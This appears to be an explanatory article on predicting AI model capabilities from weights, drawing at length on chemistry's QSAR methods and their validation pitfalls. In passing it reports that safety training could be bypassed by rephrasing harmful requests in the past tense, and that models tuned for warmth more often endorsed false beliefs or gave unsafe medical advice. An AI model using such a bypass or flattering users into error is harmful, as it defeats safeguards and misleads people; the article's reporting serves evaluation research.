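# Predicting an AI Model's Capabilities from Its Internal Structure, and When the Extrapolation Fails

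## From molecules to neural networks: the prediction problem

Predicting a property from structure means estimating how something will behave from its make-up, without testing it. Chemists have tried to do this since at least 1868, when Alexander Crum Brown and Thomas Richard Fraser argued that a substance's effect on the body must depend on its chemical composition, but said they knew of no attempt to state the law connecting the two. Researchers now attempt something similar with neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and most other modern AI. They try to use the numbers inside a network to predict what it can do, or what a larger network will be able to do.

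Boiling points are a simple example. Among the alkanes, the plain hydrocarbons of natural gas and petrol, the boiling point rises with the number of carbon atoms, so a chemist who has measured the small ones can estimate the next. Counting carbons is not always enough, because butane and isobutane have four each but boil about eleven degrees Celsius apart. In 1947 the chemist Harry Wiener introduced a number that distinguishes them. It is the number of bonds on the shortest path between two carbon atoms, added up over every pair. Butane's carbons form a straight chain, which gives 1+1+1+2+2+3 = 10. Isobutane has three carbons around a central one, which gives 1+1+1+2+2+2 = 9, and it boils at the lower temperature.

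Wiener's number is a *descriptor*, a number that chemists compute from structure and use as a predictor. The measured quantity they want to predict, here the boiling point, is the *endpoint*. A *quantitative structure–activity relationship* (QSAR) is a statistical model that predicts a molecule's activity or property from such descriptors; where the target is a physical property, chemists speak of QSPR. In outline, each of these models has the form

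activity = f(descriptors) + error,

and chemists find f by fitting it to compounds they have already measured. The whole approach rests on the assumption that similar molecules behave similarly, which usually holds and sometimes fails badly.

### What there is to measure in a network

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a *weight*, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs, and they stay fixed once training ends. *Activations* are the values the units take while the network processes an input, so they change from one input to the next. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training.

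The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes *pretraining* as the stage of training in which developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, to give it a broad base of information. *Post-training* then refines the resulting base model through fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) or reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. A model's *recipe* consists of its architecture, data, optimizer settings (which govern how training adjusts the weights) and post-training.

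A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the most widely used, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from chemistry to law. A *capability* is what a model can do on a defined task under a stated way of testing it. An *internal descriptor* is a number that researchers compute from a network's weights or activations. Researchers get activations by running the network on some input, which need not come from the benchmark. They can compute descriptors of weights without any data.

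The table pairs these terms with their chemical counterparts. The pairing is an analogy, not a result from either field.

| Chemistry | Neural networks | Role in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule | Trained model, at a given checkpoint | The object whose behaviour is in question |
| Chemical series: compounds with a common core | Model family: models with a common base model or training recipe | Close relatives, and so not independent cases |
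| Molecular descriptor, such as Wiener's number | Internal descriptor, such as a summary of one weight matrix | The predictor |
| Assay: a laboratory procedure for measuring activity | Benchmark protocol: questions, prompt format and scoring rule | The procedure that yields the endpoint |

### Three different predictions

Predicting capabilities from internals can mean judging a finished model without testing it, forecasting a later point in the same training run, or forecasting a larger model from smaller ones. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

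*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a finished model's benchmark scores from its weight matrices. For each matrix W, Zhang and colleagues compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions, and estimate how quickly the larger half of them tails off. This gives one number per matrix. A standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has seven such matrices in each block, so the numbers fill a table with seven rows and one column per block. They then find the models with the most similar tables and average those models' known scores, weighting the most similar models most heavily.

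They acknowledge that the step from similar spectra to similar scores is an assumption, and it closely resembles the chemists' assumption about similar molecules. Model families pose another problem, because many checkpoints in public repositories share one pretrained backbone and differ only in their post-training, which hardly changes the table. The table is therefore useful for tracing a model's origin, but less useful for detecting what post-training has added.

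Other researchers want to read more from the weights than a score. The benchmark *WeightBench* (2026) includes ten tasks in which an AI agent must diagnose a network without running it. In one, the agent looks for a transformer's *induction heads*, small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In another, it compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and names the concept the model was taught. The strongest results so far are on small networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned to read raw weights, with code to do the arithmetic, simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy on held-out cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has also read small networks from their raw weights alone, according to *Computation, not weight access* (2026), but it relied on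 code and repeated evaluation to edit larger language models. Critics have questioned how much the raw weights add to predictions of an edit's effect.

Forecasting within a training run is a different problem, because the model of interest does not exist yet and the forecaster has only its earlier checkpoints to examine. The forecaster looks for a *precursor*, an internal structure that forms before the ability it supports. If a circuit reliably appeared a few thousand training steps before an ability, its appearance could be used as a warning, and those steps would be the *lead time*.

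To forecast a larger model's capabilities, researchers train or collect smaller models, measure how some quantity changes with size, and extend the trend. This is the hardest of the three tasks. A finished model's weights already determine how it will respond to a given prompt, apart from random choices in generating text, so the difficulty is extracting that information. For a forecast within a training run, the final weights don't exist yet, but the architecture and data normally stay the same. The larger model has no weights to inspect yet, and its matrices will have different shapes, so a descriptor has to mean the same thing at both sizes. If none of the smaller models displays an ability, their scores may also show no trend to extend.

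Training methods also change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from size alone. A trend across small models trained with last year's methods may therefore not apply to the large models that developers build next.

Checking the forecast is also expensive. Researchers can check a judgement about a finished model by running the benchmark, but they can't check a forecast about a larger model until it has been trained. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few forecasters get many attempts.

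### Why not simply test the model?

For a finished model and a known task, testing usually is the better option. The case for prediction begins where tests run out.

A developer can test a new model for a dangerous ability only after paying to train it, when the ability, if there is one, already exists. Testing checkpoints during training helps, but it shows only what the model can do at that point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train new models, and counts this among the gaps in current science.

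Tests also cover only the tasks someone thought of. The same report gives the example of safety training that users could bypass by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense. It also describes a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Benchmarks did not reveal the problem, because these models' scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

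A predictor fitted to MMLU scores estimates only MMLU scores, so it misses any task that nobody thought to include in the benchmark. To cover such tasks, a method would have to find mechanisms in the network that nobody had looked for, which is much harder than ranking models.

A model's benchmark score also depends on how the prompt is formatted. Many benchmarks show the model a few worked examples before each question, separated by a character that the evaluator chooses. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 such characters and changed nothing else. The gap between the best and worst choice on MMLU ranged from 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, and they could put any of the models they compared in first place by picking the character. GPT-4o, a commercial model, scored 78.59 with "@" and 32.97 with "?". On a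 test of common-sense questions, the gap was wider for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion one, so a larger model is not necessarily less sensitive to the choice.

Newer models have shown the same weakness in milder form. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the wording and layout of benchmark questions without changing the correct answers. Typos, stray spaces and similar damage to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points and GPT-5's by about 9.3, averaged over the worst variant on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks. A single alteration changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers to such changes. This is an upper bound because they ran each prompt only once, so the figure includes ordinary randomness in the answers. *Frontier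 Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, notes that settings outside the prompt, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, can also be enough to reorder leading models.

This is usually an argument against trusting benchmarks, but it is also a problem for predicting scores from weights. GPT-4o's weights presumably did not change between the "@" and the "?", so any descriptor computed from the weights alone would have been identical in both cases and could not have predicted both the score of 79 and the score of 33. A prediction from weights therefore has to specify the test protocol, much as a toxicity prediction has to specify the assay. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists the minimum a study should publish: the exact prompt template, the decoding settings, the policy on item order, the number of prompt variants and the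 rule for combining results. Without these details, the score to be predicted is not well defined.

### The hope, as researchers put it in 2025

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain how the parts of a network produce its behaviour. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025), with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. They consider it difficult, and "arguably impossible", to predict accurately how a model will behave in new situations without understanding its internals. They hope that this understanding would help predict a model's behaviour in untested situations and which capabilities will arise during training or fine-tuning.

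The most ambitious hope for predicting behavior in untested situations is to list every mechanism in a network and confirm that none of them concerns, say, bioweapons. Researchers call this *enumerative safety*. It would address the complaint that tests cover only what someone thought of, but it requires breaking the network completely into parts, and Sharkey and colleagues write that current methods for doing so lack solid foundations.

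The review is optimistic about predicting capabilities that arise in training, but the evidence is thinner. Wei and colleagues observed in 2022 that some abilities seem to emerge as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of scoring rule can create that appearance. Some evidence suggests that networks learn in stages, and in experiments with synthetic data, new capabilities coincided with abrupt changes in the direction the weights moved during training. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that the formation of induction heads is associated with *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt itself.

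These findings are about timing, but a circuit that appears at the same time as an ability gives no warning of it. To forecast the ability, the circuit would have to reliably appear first. Sharkey and colleagues do not claim that circuits do this. They describe a long-term hope of linking small mechanisms to large-scale structure, such as the changing shape of the loss landscape (the way a model's error varies with its weights) as models grow. They think this will require methods that follow mechanisms as they change throughout learning, in addition to better descriptions of finished networks. They would also like to tie new capabilities to properties of the training data.

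The review treats separately abilities that a model does not display but that better prompting or fine-tuning could *elicit*. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning improves capabilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits. Other experiments showed that fine-tuning can mask an ability of the base model, and that simple changes restore it. A low score may therefore reflect post-training rather than the network's limits, and an internal method for distinguishing the two would be valuable even when testing requires few resources. A basic obstacle, according to Sharkey and colleagues, is that capabilities often play out over many steps of output, while most interpretability research examines how a network produces a single step.

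## How chemical predictions fare on new compounds

Chemists have fitted structure–activity equations since the 1960s, so they have had many chances to test their predictions on new compounds. The predictions are often good for compounds closely related to those used to fit the equation. For other compounds, the errors can be far larger than the equation's own statistics suggest, yet many chemists relied on such statistics for years.

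### The Hansch equation

Crum Brown and Fraser wrote their idea of 1868 as Φ = f(C), where Φ is the physiological action of a substance and C its constitution, but they had no way to put a number on C. Louis Hammett supplied one kind of number in the 1930s. He looked at how a *substituent*, a group of atoms that replaces a hydrogen, changes the strength of benzoic acid, and defined

σ = log(K_X / K_H),

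where K_H is the ionization constant of benzoic acid and K_X that of the acid with the substituent. A nitro group opposite the acid group has a σ of about 0.78, so it makes the acid about six times stronger. The same constants, multiplied by a factor for each reaction, turned out to describe the effect of substituents on many other reactions.

Muratov, Bajorath and colleagues (2020), in *QSAR without borders*, trace the start of QSAR to a 1962 paper by Corwin Hansch and colleagues, and count some 20,000 papers on the subject since then. In 1964 Hansch and Toshio Fujita set out the equation that now bears Hansch's name. A common form is

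log(1/C) = −k₁(log P)² + k₂ log P + k₃σ + k₄.

C is the concentration that produces a fixed effect, such as halving the growth of a bacterium. A potent compound needs only a low concentration, so log(1/C) rises with potency. P is the ratio of the compound's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, to its concentration in water after the two liquids have settled. Log P measures how readily the compound moves from water into fat. The squared term has a minus sign because a drug has to cross both watery and fatty layers to reach its target. A compound with a very low log P does not enter membranes, and one with a very high log P gets stuck in them, so potency peaks in between, at log P = k₂/(2k₁). The term k₃σ represents the electronic effect that Hammett measured, and k₄ is a baseline. Chemists often add a term for the substituent's size. They find the k's by regression on compounds they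 have already tested.

Spencer Free and James Wilson published a simpler scheme in the same year. It adds a fixed contribution for each substituent at each position to a base value for the series. It needs no measurements of log P or σ and can make predictions for untested combinations of familiar substituents, but not for a substituent that none of the tested compounds has.

Both methods worked best within one chemical series. Muratov and colleagues explain that only the substituents vary within a series, so small changes in structure should produce small changes in potency. If the whole series also acts on one target in the same way, a few terms can describe the differences between its members, and k₄ accounts for what they share. A compound with a different core may bind differently, so there is no reason for the old coefficients to hold. Even within a series, predictions can fail at an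 occasional activity cliff, where two nearly identical compounds have very different potencies.

### Scoring left-out compounds and new ones

The cheapest check on an equation uses the compounds already in hand. In *leave-one-out cross-validation* the chemist removes one compound, refits the equation to the rest, predicts the missing compound, and repeats this for every compound in the set. The squared errors add up to PRESS, the predictive residual sum of squares. SS is the sum of the squared differences between the observed activities and their mean. The score is

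q² = 1 − PRESS/SS.

Perfect predictions give a q² of 1. A q² of zero means that guessing the mean every time would have done equally well, and a negative value means it would have done better.

Suppose four compounds have activities of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a model predicts 5.5, 6.2, 6.6 and 7.4 for them when each is left out. PRESS is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.81. The mean activity is 6.5, so SS is 5 and q² is 1 − 0.81/5, or about 0.84, which makes the model look good.

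The chemist then makes three new compounds. The equation predicts 7.2, 6.4 and 7.1, and the measured values are 6, 7 and 8. The squared errors add up to 2.61. To calculate an external R², the chemist has to choose a mean for the comparison. With the mean of the original four compounds, 6.5, R² is 1 − 2.61/2.75, or about 0.05. With the mean of the three new compounds, 7, it is 1 − 2.61/2, or about −0.31.

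Specialists disagree about which reference to use. Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015), in *Beware of R2*, recommend the mean of the new compounds, which is simpler and gives the lower score. Todeschini, Ballabio and Grisoni (2016), in *Beware of Unreliable Q2!*, tested five external scores against four mathematical conditions and found that only Q²F3 met them all. Q²F3 divides the average squared error on the new compounds by the average squared deviation within the training set, then subtracts the result from 1. It would give these three predictions about 0.30. The root mean squared error (RMSE), which Alexander and colleagues want researchers to report alongside R², avoids the dispute because it needs no reference. In this example, it roughly doubles, from 0.45 for the left-out compounds to 0.93 for the new ones.

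They also want it because R² depends on how widely the tested compounds vary. In one of their examples, R² rises from 0.49 to 0.79 when they add compounds with a wider range of activities but exactly the same errors. A predictor of benchmark scores would likewise get a higher R² on a test set that ranged from very weak to very strong language models.

Some users only need to know how compounds rank. Alexander and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the melting points of ionic liquids and tested it on 154 of them. R² was only 0.17, because the predictions were too low for liquids with low melting points and too high for liquids with high melting points. But the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.66, which may be enough for a chemist deciding which candidates to make first.

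### High q², poor predictions

Golbraikh and Tropsha's *Beware of q2!* (2002) showed that a high q² does not prove that a model can predict, although by the end of the 1990s chemists often took a q² above 0.5 as proof. They described the molecules in several data sets with two-dimensional descriptors and predicted each compound's activity from its nearest neighbours, much as Zhang and colleagues predict a language model's capabilities from those of models with similar spectral tables. The models' q² on the training set did not correlate with their accuracy on a separate test set in any of the data sets. Golbraikh and Tropsha concluded that a high q² is necessary but not sufficient for a model to predict well, that this holds generally for models developed with leave-one-out cross-validation, and that only external validation can establish that a model is reliable.

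Their paper also proposed criteria for external validation, which many chemists adopted. Some of the criteria were faulty because they relied on lines fitted through the plot of observed against predicted values, and a fitted line can correct a systematic error in the model's predictions. Alexander and colleagues, who included Tropsha, constructed an example that passes the test-set criteria with a correlation of 1, although its errors are so large that the proper R² is −1.28. External validation therefore requires a sound measure of accuracy as well as new compounds.

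The most thorough demonstration of the problem uses a small data set that has become a standard test for methods of choosing descriptors. David Selwood and colleagues measured the activity of 31 relatives of the antibiotic antimycin against filarial worms and compiled 53 descriptors for each, including partial charges, surface area, melting point and log P. Kubinyi's *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models* (2004) considers all 317,682 linear equations that use up to four of these descriptors. The best one uses three and has a correlation of 0.85 with the measured activities and a q² of 0.65, which made it a good model by the usual standards.

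Kubinyi first asked whether chance could have produced it. Someone who tries enough descriptors will find one that fits by chance, which is called a *chance correlation*. A random descriptor has a 5% chance of passing the usual significance test, so with 53 unrelated random descriptors the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵³, or about 93%. Kubinyi quotes a 1973 warning from Stefan Unger and Hansch that careless modelling produces "statistical unicorns, beasts that exist on paper but not in reality". The danger has grown with the supply of descriptors. In Kubinyi's description, a typical project has about 30 compounds and 1,500 descriptors from a software package, which allows roughly 210 billion four-descriptor equations.

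Internal descriptors of neural networks are just as plentiful. The spectral table of a transformer with 32 blocks has 224 entries. Zhang and colleagues compare whole tables, but a researcher looking for the four most predictive entries would have to choose from about 100 million combinations.

Outcome scrambling, or *Y-scrambling*, checks for chance correlation. The chemist shuffles the measured activities among the compounds, which destroys any real relationship with structure, and then searches again for the best equation. Many repetitions show how good an equation the search can find by chance alone. The chemist has to redo the whole search after every shuffle. Keeping the three original descriptors and only refitting their coefficients makes the test too easy to pass, because the original descriptors were selected to fit the real data and not the shuffled data.

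Kubinyi ran the scrambling test a thousand times with the three descriptors fixed and a thousand times with a full descriptor search on each run. He compared the equations by their F statistic, which is higher when an equation explains more of the variation relative to what it leaves unexplained. The real equation had an F of 23.3. With the descriptors fixed, 99% of the scrambled runs stayed below 9.9, and with a full search that limit rose to 16.0. Replacing the activities or the descriptors with random numbers raised it to at most 21.2, still below the real equation's F, so the equation was not a chance correlation. By extrapolation, Kubinyi estimated that the search would need some 120 to 150 random descriptors before more than 5% of its best equations beat the real one.

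Kubinyi then split the 31 compounds at random into 21 for training and 10 for testing, a thousand times, and searched all 317,682 equations again for each training set. About 75% of the winning equations had a q² above 0.6. On the ten test compounds, only 1.6% had an external R² above 0.6 and about 44% scored above zero, so most of the equations predicted worse than a constant guess. The paper also reports that 56 of the thousand equations exceeded 0.6 on both measures, which is incompatible with the 1.6% figure but is still fewer than one in ten.

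An equation can pass the scrambling test and still predict badly, because the test shows only whether the descriptors contain any information about activity, not whether the search picked the right equation. With 21 compounds, many of the candidate equations fit almost equally well, and the best-fitting one probably also fits chance patterns in those 21 measurements. Leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't catch this if the chemist has already used all 21 compounds to choose the descriptors. Removing a compound then changes the coefficients slightly, but the choice of descriptors still reflects its measured activity.

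*Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* (Baumann and Baumann, 2014) calls the result model selection bias. It arises even when the chemist chooses the equation with the lowest cross-validated error, because the lowest of many estimated errors is likely to be too low.

### When cross-validation is the better choice

In 2003, Douglas Hawkins, Subhash Basak and Denise Mills used a theoretical argument and tests on a large data set to assess whether chemists should hold back some compounds to test a model. They concluded that this is wasteful when there are dozens of compounds rather than hundreds, and that cross-validation is much better if done properly. Medical statisticians have made the same case. *Validation in prediction research* (2018) calls for an end to random data splitting altogether, on the grounds that cross-validation and bootstrapping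 use small samples more efficiently, while large samples are better used to find out how performance varies between settings.

A small test set gives an unreliable measure of how well a model predicts. Kubinyi gives the example of 31 steroids, one of which is an outlier. When the outlier was among the ten test compounds, the model had a q² of 0.73 and an external R² of 0.48. When it was in the training set and ten other compounds were used for testing, q² fell to 0.45 and the external R² rose to 0.91. The model could therefore look good or bad at predicting new compounds depending on the split. The second split also counts against Golbraikh and Tropsha's view that a predictive model must at least have a high q², since its q² is below their threshold of 0.5.

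Proper cross-validation repeats the whole search, including the choice of descriptors, each time compounds are left out. Baumann and Baumann recommend *double cross-validation*, which has two loops. The outer loop sets some compounds aside. The inner loop repeatedly splits the remaining ones to choose the equation, and only then does the chemist predict the compounds set aside. The chemist repeats all this with different compounds set aside and averages the errors. In simulations and on real data, Baumann and Baumann found that this method estimated the error without bias and gave a more realistic picture than a single test set. It validates the procedure for building a model rather than the final equation, because each round may choose a different equation and the final one, fitted to all the compounds, is not itself tested.

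Cross-validation is therefore justified when data are scarce, the chemist repeats every modeling choice in each round, and the compounds of interest resemble those already measured. It cannot show how well an equation will perform on a kind of compound that is missing from the data.

This last condition is easy to confuse with the problem of selection. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* describes the "Kubinyi paradox" as the finding that the best cross-validated models did worst on new compounds, and attributes it to data sets with only a few chemical series. Kubinyi himself found only that cross-validated scores and scores on new compounds are unrelated. The paper's explanation also does not fit the Selwood result, because those equations failed on test compounds picked at random from the same small set, not on a new series.

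### How the choice of test compounds changes the score

Larger data sets reduce the selection problem, but predicting new kinds of compound remains difficult. Chemists can simulate this challenge by choosing which compounds to hold back for testing. A *random split* ignores structure. A *scaffold split* groups molecules by their core and puts each whole group in either the training set or the test set. A *cluster split* does the same with groups of molecules that are similar overall, and a *time split* trains on earlier compounds and tests on later ones.

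Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025), in *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, applied the first three to the same 33,118 molecules, which the US National Cancer Institute had tested on 60 cancer cell lines. They clustered the molecules in two ways. Butina clustering groups molecules directly by similarity, while the UMAP method first compresses their descriptors into fewer dimensions. The similarity in the table is the Tanimoto coefficient, which is the number of small structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in either. The hit rate is the share of a model's 100 top-ranked molecules that were potent, and the figures are for Transformer-CNN, one of the study's four models.

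| Split | Average similarity to the nearest training molecule | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.717 | 67.7% |
| Scaffold | 0.625 | 64.5% |
| Butina clusters | 0.417 | 43.6% |
| UMAP clusters | 0.375 | 33.3% |

The UMAP hit rate comes from three of the seven test groups. The model had more training data for these groups than under the other splits, so a shortage of data does not explain the low hit rate. The scaffold split was barely harder than the random one. Guo and colleagues point out that two cores can differ by a single atom, as benzene and pyridine do, and still count as different scaffolds. The drugs vorinostat and pyroxamide differ in this way and inhibit one of their shared targets almost equally strongly.

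The split also changed which model looked best. On a breast cancer cell line, a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) had a hit rate of 97% under the random split, and GEM, a pretrained neural network, had 94%. Under the UMAP split, the random forest fell to 43% and GEM to 67%. A laboratory that relied on the random split would have picked the model that did worse on unfamiliar molecules.

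The drop in performance under a scaffold split varies considerably across other data sets. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) reports that, on 2,039 molecules, the best model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positives above negatives, fell only from 0.972 to 0.959. The drop was much larger in *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), where a standard model's RMSE for solubility in water rose from 1.08 to 1.49 on a logarithmic scale. This means the typical error grew from a factor of about 12 to about 31.

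Splitting public language models randomly into training and test sets has the same weakness as splitting molecules randomly. Members of one model family usually end up in both sets, so a predictor can score well by recognizing the family.

Some researchers also criticize harder splits. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites early work by Robert Sheridan, who found that splits with very dissimilar test compounds give scores that are too pessimistic, and that time splits give scores closest to performance in real use. Time splits are the gold standard, according to the survey, but most public benchmarks lack the dates they require. The survey also reports an objection that UMAP clusters are very unequal in size, which may make scores more variable. In Guo and colleagues' data, the clusters ranged from 1,801 to 7,620 molecules.

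Almendra and Falcao (2026), in *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*, made time splits from public data using the year each compound first appeared in a publication. They collected 43,573 compounds tested against 14 human proteins and trained four kinds of model to separate potent compounds from the rest. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for results no better than chance. In cross-validation on the training data, the average was about 0.75 for the random split and 0.73 for the time split, so these scores did not indicate the difference that followed.

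| Test compounds | Average score | Median similarity to the nearest training compound |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.72 | 0.750 |
| Random, without close relatives of training compounds | 0.48 | 0.465 |
| Most recent | 0.19 | 0.287 |
| Most recent, without close relatives | 0.15 | 0.280 |

Removing close relatives also makes the test set smaller, so Almendra and Falcao checked a random subset of the same reduced size. The models scored 0.73 on it, which rules out size as the cause of the drop. A better algorithm did not help either, as all four kinds of model deteriorated in much the same way. Scores for recent compounds varied widely between proteins, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

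Almendra and Falcao conclude that structural novelty alone does not explain the drop over time, but their similarity figures do not settle this. The recent compounds were much less similar to the training data (0.287) than the random compounds that remained after filtering (0.465), so the two groups differed in structural novelty as well as date. A fair comparison would need old and new compounds that are equally similar to the training data.

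Splitting data by publication year may also set a harder test than the predictions chemists need to make. Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023) note in *SIMPD* that published compounds often come from unrelated groups, whereas chemists on a company project design later compounds using what they learned from earlier ones. Using the real dates from 138 projects at the drug company Novartis, they found that random splits usually gave scores that were too high. Splits that tested on the compounds with the fewest close relatives usually gave scores that were too low, though for some projects even these scores were too high. The later compounds tended to resemble one another more than they resembled the earlier ones, and they were larger and harder to make. The team wrote an algorithm that searches undated data for splits with these differences. These splits gave scores closer to those on the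 real later compounds than random splits did, but the scores were still usually too high.

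## Applicability domains in chemistry

A score such as R² describes a whole set of predictions, but a chemist deciding whether to make one compound needs to know how far to trust the prediction for that compound. An *applicability domain* is the range of cases for which tests have shown a predictor to be reliable. Sushko (2011), in *Applicability domain of QSAR models*, illustrates the idea with points that follow a straight line between −1 and 1 and depart from it elsewhere. A line fitted to the points inside that interval fits them very well, but the quality of the fit does not show where the line stops being accurate.

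Regulators have asked for a stated domain since November 2004, when the OECD adopted five principles for QSAR models meant for regulatory use. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) lists them as a defined endpoint, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of fit and predictivity, and a mechanistic interpretation if possible. REACH, the EU chemicals law that came into force in 2007, lets companies use predictions where test data are lacking, provided they justify the model. Many chemists still leave the domain out. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025) found no explicit domain for 32 of the thyroid disruption models it covers, about 37%.

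### Measuring distance from the training data

The oldest methods compare a new compound's descriptors with those of the training compounds and ignore the activities. The simplest, the *bounding box*, accepts a new compound if each of its descriptors falls within the range of the training values. This assumes that the training compounds fill the box evenly, which they rarely do. If the larger molecules in a training set also have the higher log P, a small molecule with a high log P can pass both range checks even though the set contains nothing like it.

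Chemists can reduce this problem by using principal component analysis to rotate the axes to the main directions of variation in the data before drawing the box. They can also use the *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains every training compound. The hull excludes the empty corners, but it is hard to compute with many descriptors and, like both boxes, it includes any holes in the middle of the data.

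*Leverage* comes from linear regression. Let X be a table with one row for each of the n training compounds and p columns, one for each descriptor and a column of ones for the intercept. If x is the new compound's row, written as a column, its leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

The training compounds' leverages add up to p, so their average is p/n. The usual cut-off is three times the average. If the linear equation is correct and the measurement noise has variance σ², the squared error for a new compound with leverage h averages σ²(1 + h), where the σ²h term comes from uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

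With a single descriptor the formula reduces to

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Suppose five training compounds have a log P of 1 and five have a log P of 3. The mean is 2 and the sum of squares is 10, so the leverage is h = 0.1 + (x − 2)²/10. With p = 2, the cut-off is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6, and the domain runs from about −0.24 to 4.24. A compound with a log P of 4.2 is inside the domain, even though it is 1.2 units above the highest training value. Leverage is lowest at a log P of 2, where the nearest training compounds are a full unit away. Both results are reasonable if activity is linear in log P, but leverage does not detect a curved relationship.

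Chemists often display leverage in a *Williams plot*, which has leverage on the horizontal axis and the standardized residual (the prediction error divided by its expected size) on the vertical axis. They draw a vertical line at 3p/n and horizontal lines, usually at ±3. A compound far to the right with a small residual has an unusual structure but fits the equation, and it strongly influences the coefficients. A compound on the left with a large residual has an ordinary structure, but the equation predicts it badly, perhaps because of a faulty measurement. An untested compound has no residual, so the plot can show only its leverage.

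*Nearest-neighbour* methods use the distance to the closest training compounds instead of the distance to their centre. For molecules the usual measure is the Tanimoto similarity of two *fingerprints*, which are lists of the small structural features each molecule contains. If one fingerprint has a features, the other has b, and they share c, the similarity is

T = c / (a + b − c).

Two fingerprints with 5 and 6 features, 3 of them shared, have a similarity of 3/(5 + 6 − 3) = 3/8 = 0.375. The chemist accepts a compound if its similarity to the nearest training compound, or its average similarity to the nearest few, exceeds a threshold. This test detects the gap in the log P example, but it assumes that the fingerprint's features are the ones that matter for the endpoint, and it usually weights them equally.

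The threshold is largely a matter of choice. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) applied several thresholds to the same 18,992 candidate molecules. A threshold of 0.2465, derived from the training data, placed 93.0% of them inside the domain, while 0.35 placed 68.5% inside and 0.40 placed 55.7%.

*Density* methods count how many training compounds lie near a point. Each training compound contributes a bell-shaped hill, and the sum of the hills, up to a constant, is the density:

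f(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−dᵢ²/2s²),

where dᵢ is the distance from x to training compound i, and s sets the width of the hills. The chemist excludes compounds whose density is below some low percentile of the training compounds' own densities. The resulting domain can have holes and dents, which boxes and hulls can't, but it depends heavily on s. In the log P example, with s = 0.3, the density at a log P of 2 is about 130 times lower than at 1 or 3. With s = 1 it is slightly higher than at either, and the gap disappears. Density is also hard to estimate when there are many descriptors and few compounds.

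These methods are all still in use. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a Python library, has eleven applicability domain checks, including bounding boxes, convex hulls, leverage and nearest neighbours.

### Using the predictions themselves

An *ensemble* is a group of models for the same endpoint, which chemists build by varying the algorithm, the descriptors or the sample of training compounds. If the models predict 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 for a compound, the standard deviation is small and chemists have some reason to trust the average. If they predict 4, 6 and 8, the average is the same but much less credible. This approach assumes that models disagree where training data are sparse, but they can also agree and all be wrong, particularly if they share training data and descriptors. In a random forest, once a compound is past every decision tree's last split on a descriptor, moving it further out along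 that descriptor doesn't change the trees' predictions, so their disagreement stops growing.

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a prediction interval. The chemist sets aside some compounds for calibration, predicts their values with the model and ranks the absolute errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval with n calibration compounds, the half-width is the error whose rank is 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 19 compounds this is the 18th error, and if that error is 0.8, every interval is the prediction plus or minus 0.8. For a classifier, the method gives a set of labels instead, such as "toxic" alone, or both "toxic" and "non-toxic" when the evidence is weak.

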